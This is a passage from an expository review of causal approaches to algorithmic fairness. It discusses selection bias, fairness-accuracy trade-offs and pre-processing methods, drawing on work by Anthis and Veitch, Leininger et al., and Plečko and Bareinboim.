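| Selection on the label | 87.7 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Selection on the predictors | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.8 |

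With selection on the label, the fair model does worse than the ordinary one on the biased data but better on the unbiased data, where it does as well as a model trained on unbiased data. With selection on the predictors, the fair model does as well as the ordinary one on both. Under measurement error, the fair model again does better than the ordinary one only on the unbiased data, and it remains almost five points behind a model trained on correct records, so fairness does not fully make up for errors in the records. In each case, the fair model satisfies the matching fairness criterion to within half a percentage point and misses the other two by between 8 and 82 points. Because Anthis and Veitch built each bias to fit its causal graph, the experiment confirms their reasoning but does not show how common such biases are.

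The main limitation is that all three graphs exclude any effect of A on the true outcome. The theorem therefore does not cover the woman who defaulted because a prejudiced employer refused to hire her.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, do cover her case. They imagine a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome. Base rates in that world are equal, so demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration can all hold together, and fair predictions are also accurate. They transformed simulated data and American mortgage records to resemble such a world, and found that models trained on the transformed data satisfied the criteria together without losing accuracy. This shows that the conflict between the criteria comes from the effects of A, but fairness may still cost a lender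 money, because its borrowers repay or default in the actual world.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measured accuracy against recorded outcomes in several real datasets and found that causal fairness almost always reduced it. They calculate how much accuracy is lost by removing the effect of A along each causal path, and how much the gap between groups shrinks, so a decision-maker can see which path reduces accuracy most when blocked. They also explain why other researchers have found that equalised odds barely reduces accuracy. Equalised odds permits the perfect prediction, so the loss is small where prediction is already good.

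Part of the cost they find depends on how they define a fair prediction. In their simplest example,

W = βA + ε₁ and Y = αA + γW + ε₂,

where W, unlike in the graphs above, is a feature that A does affect. Plečko and Bareinboim require the effect along each path to be zero, so their fully fair prediction cannot use W at all and loses the information in ε₁. The residual prediction γ(W − βA) keeps this information and is still counterfactually fair. They exclude it because its direct effect of −γβ only offsets an indirect effect of γβ.

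Estimating a fair prediction from limited data also adds error and leaves some unfairness. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, for their correction at each level of ability, both shrink roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of people used for the correction. Halving them therefore takes about eight times as many people, and no other method can do much better.

A university or hospital that wants to use Anthis and Veitch's correspondences needs to know why people are missing from its data. If both the outcome and the predictors affect who is included, a fair prediction will generally fail both equalised odds and calibration. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives a way to calculate how far a given amount of selection could change a fairness measure, and warns that ignoring selection can lead to wrong causal conclusions. The data alone cannot show how much selection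 there was, but a hospital could find out by testing a random sample of the people who never came in for laboratory work.
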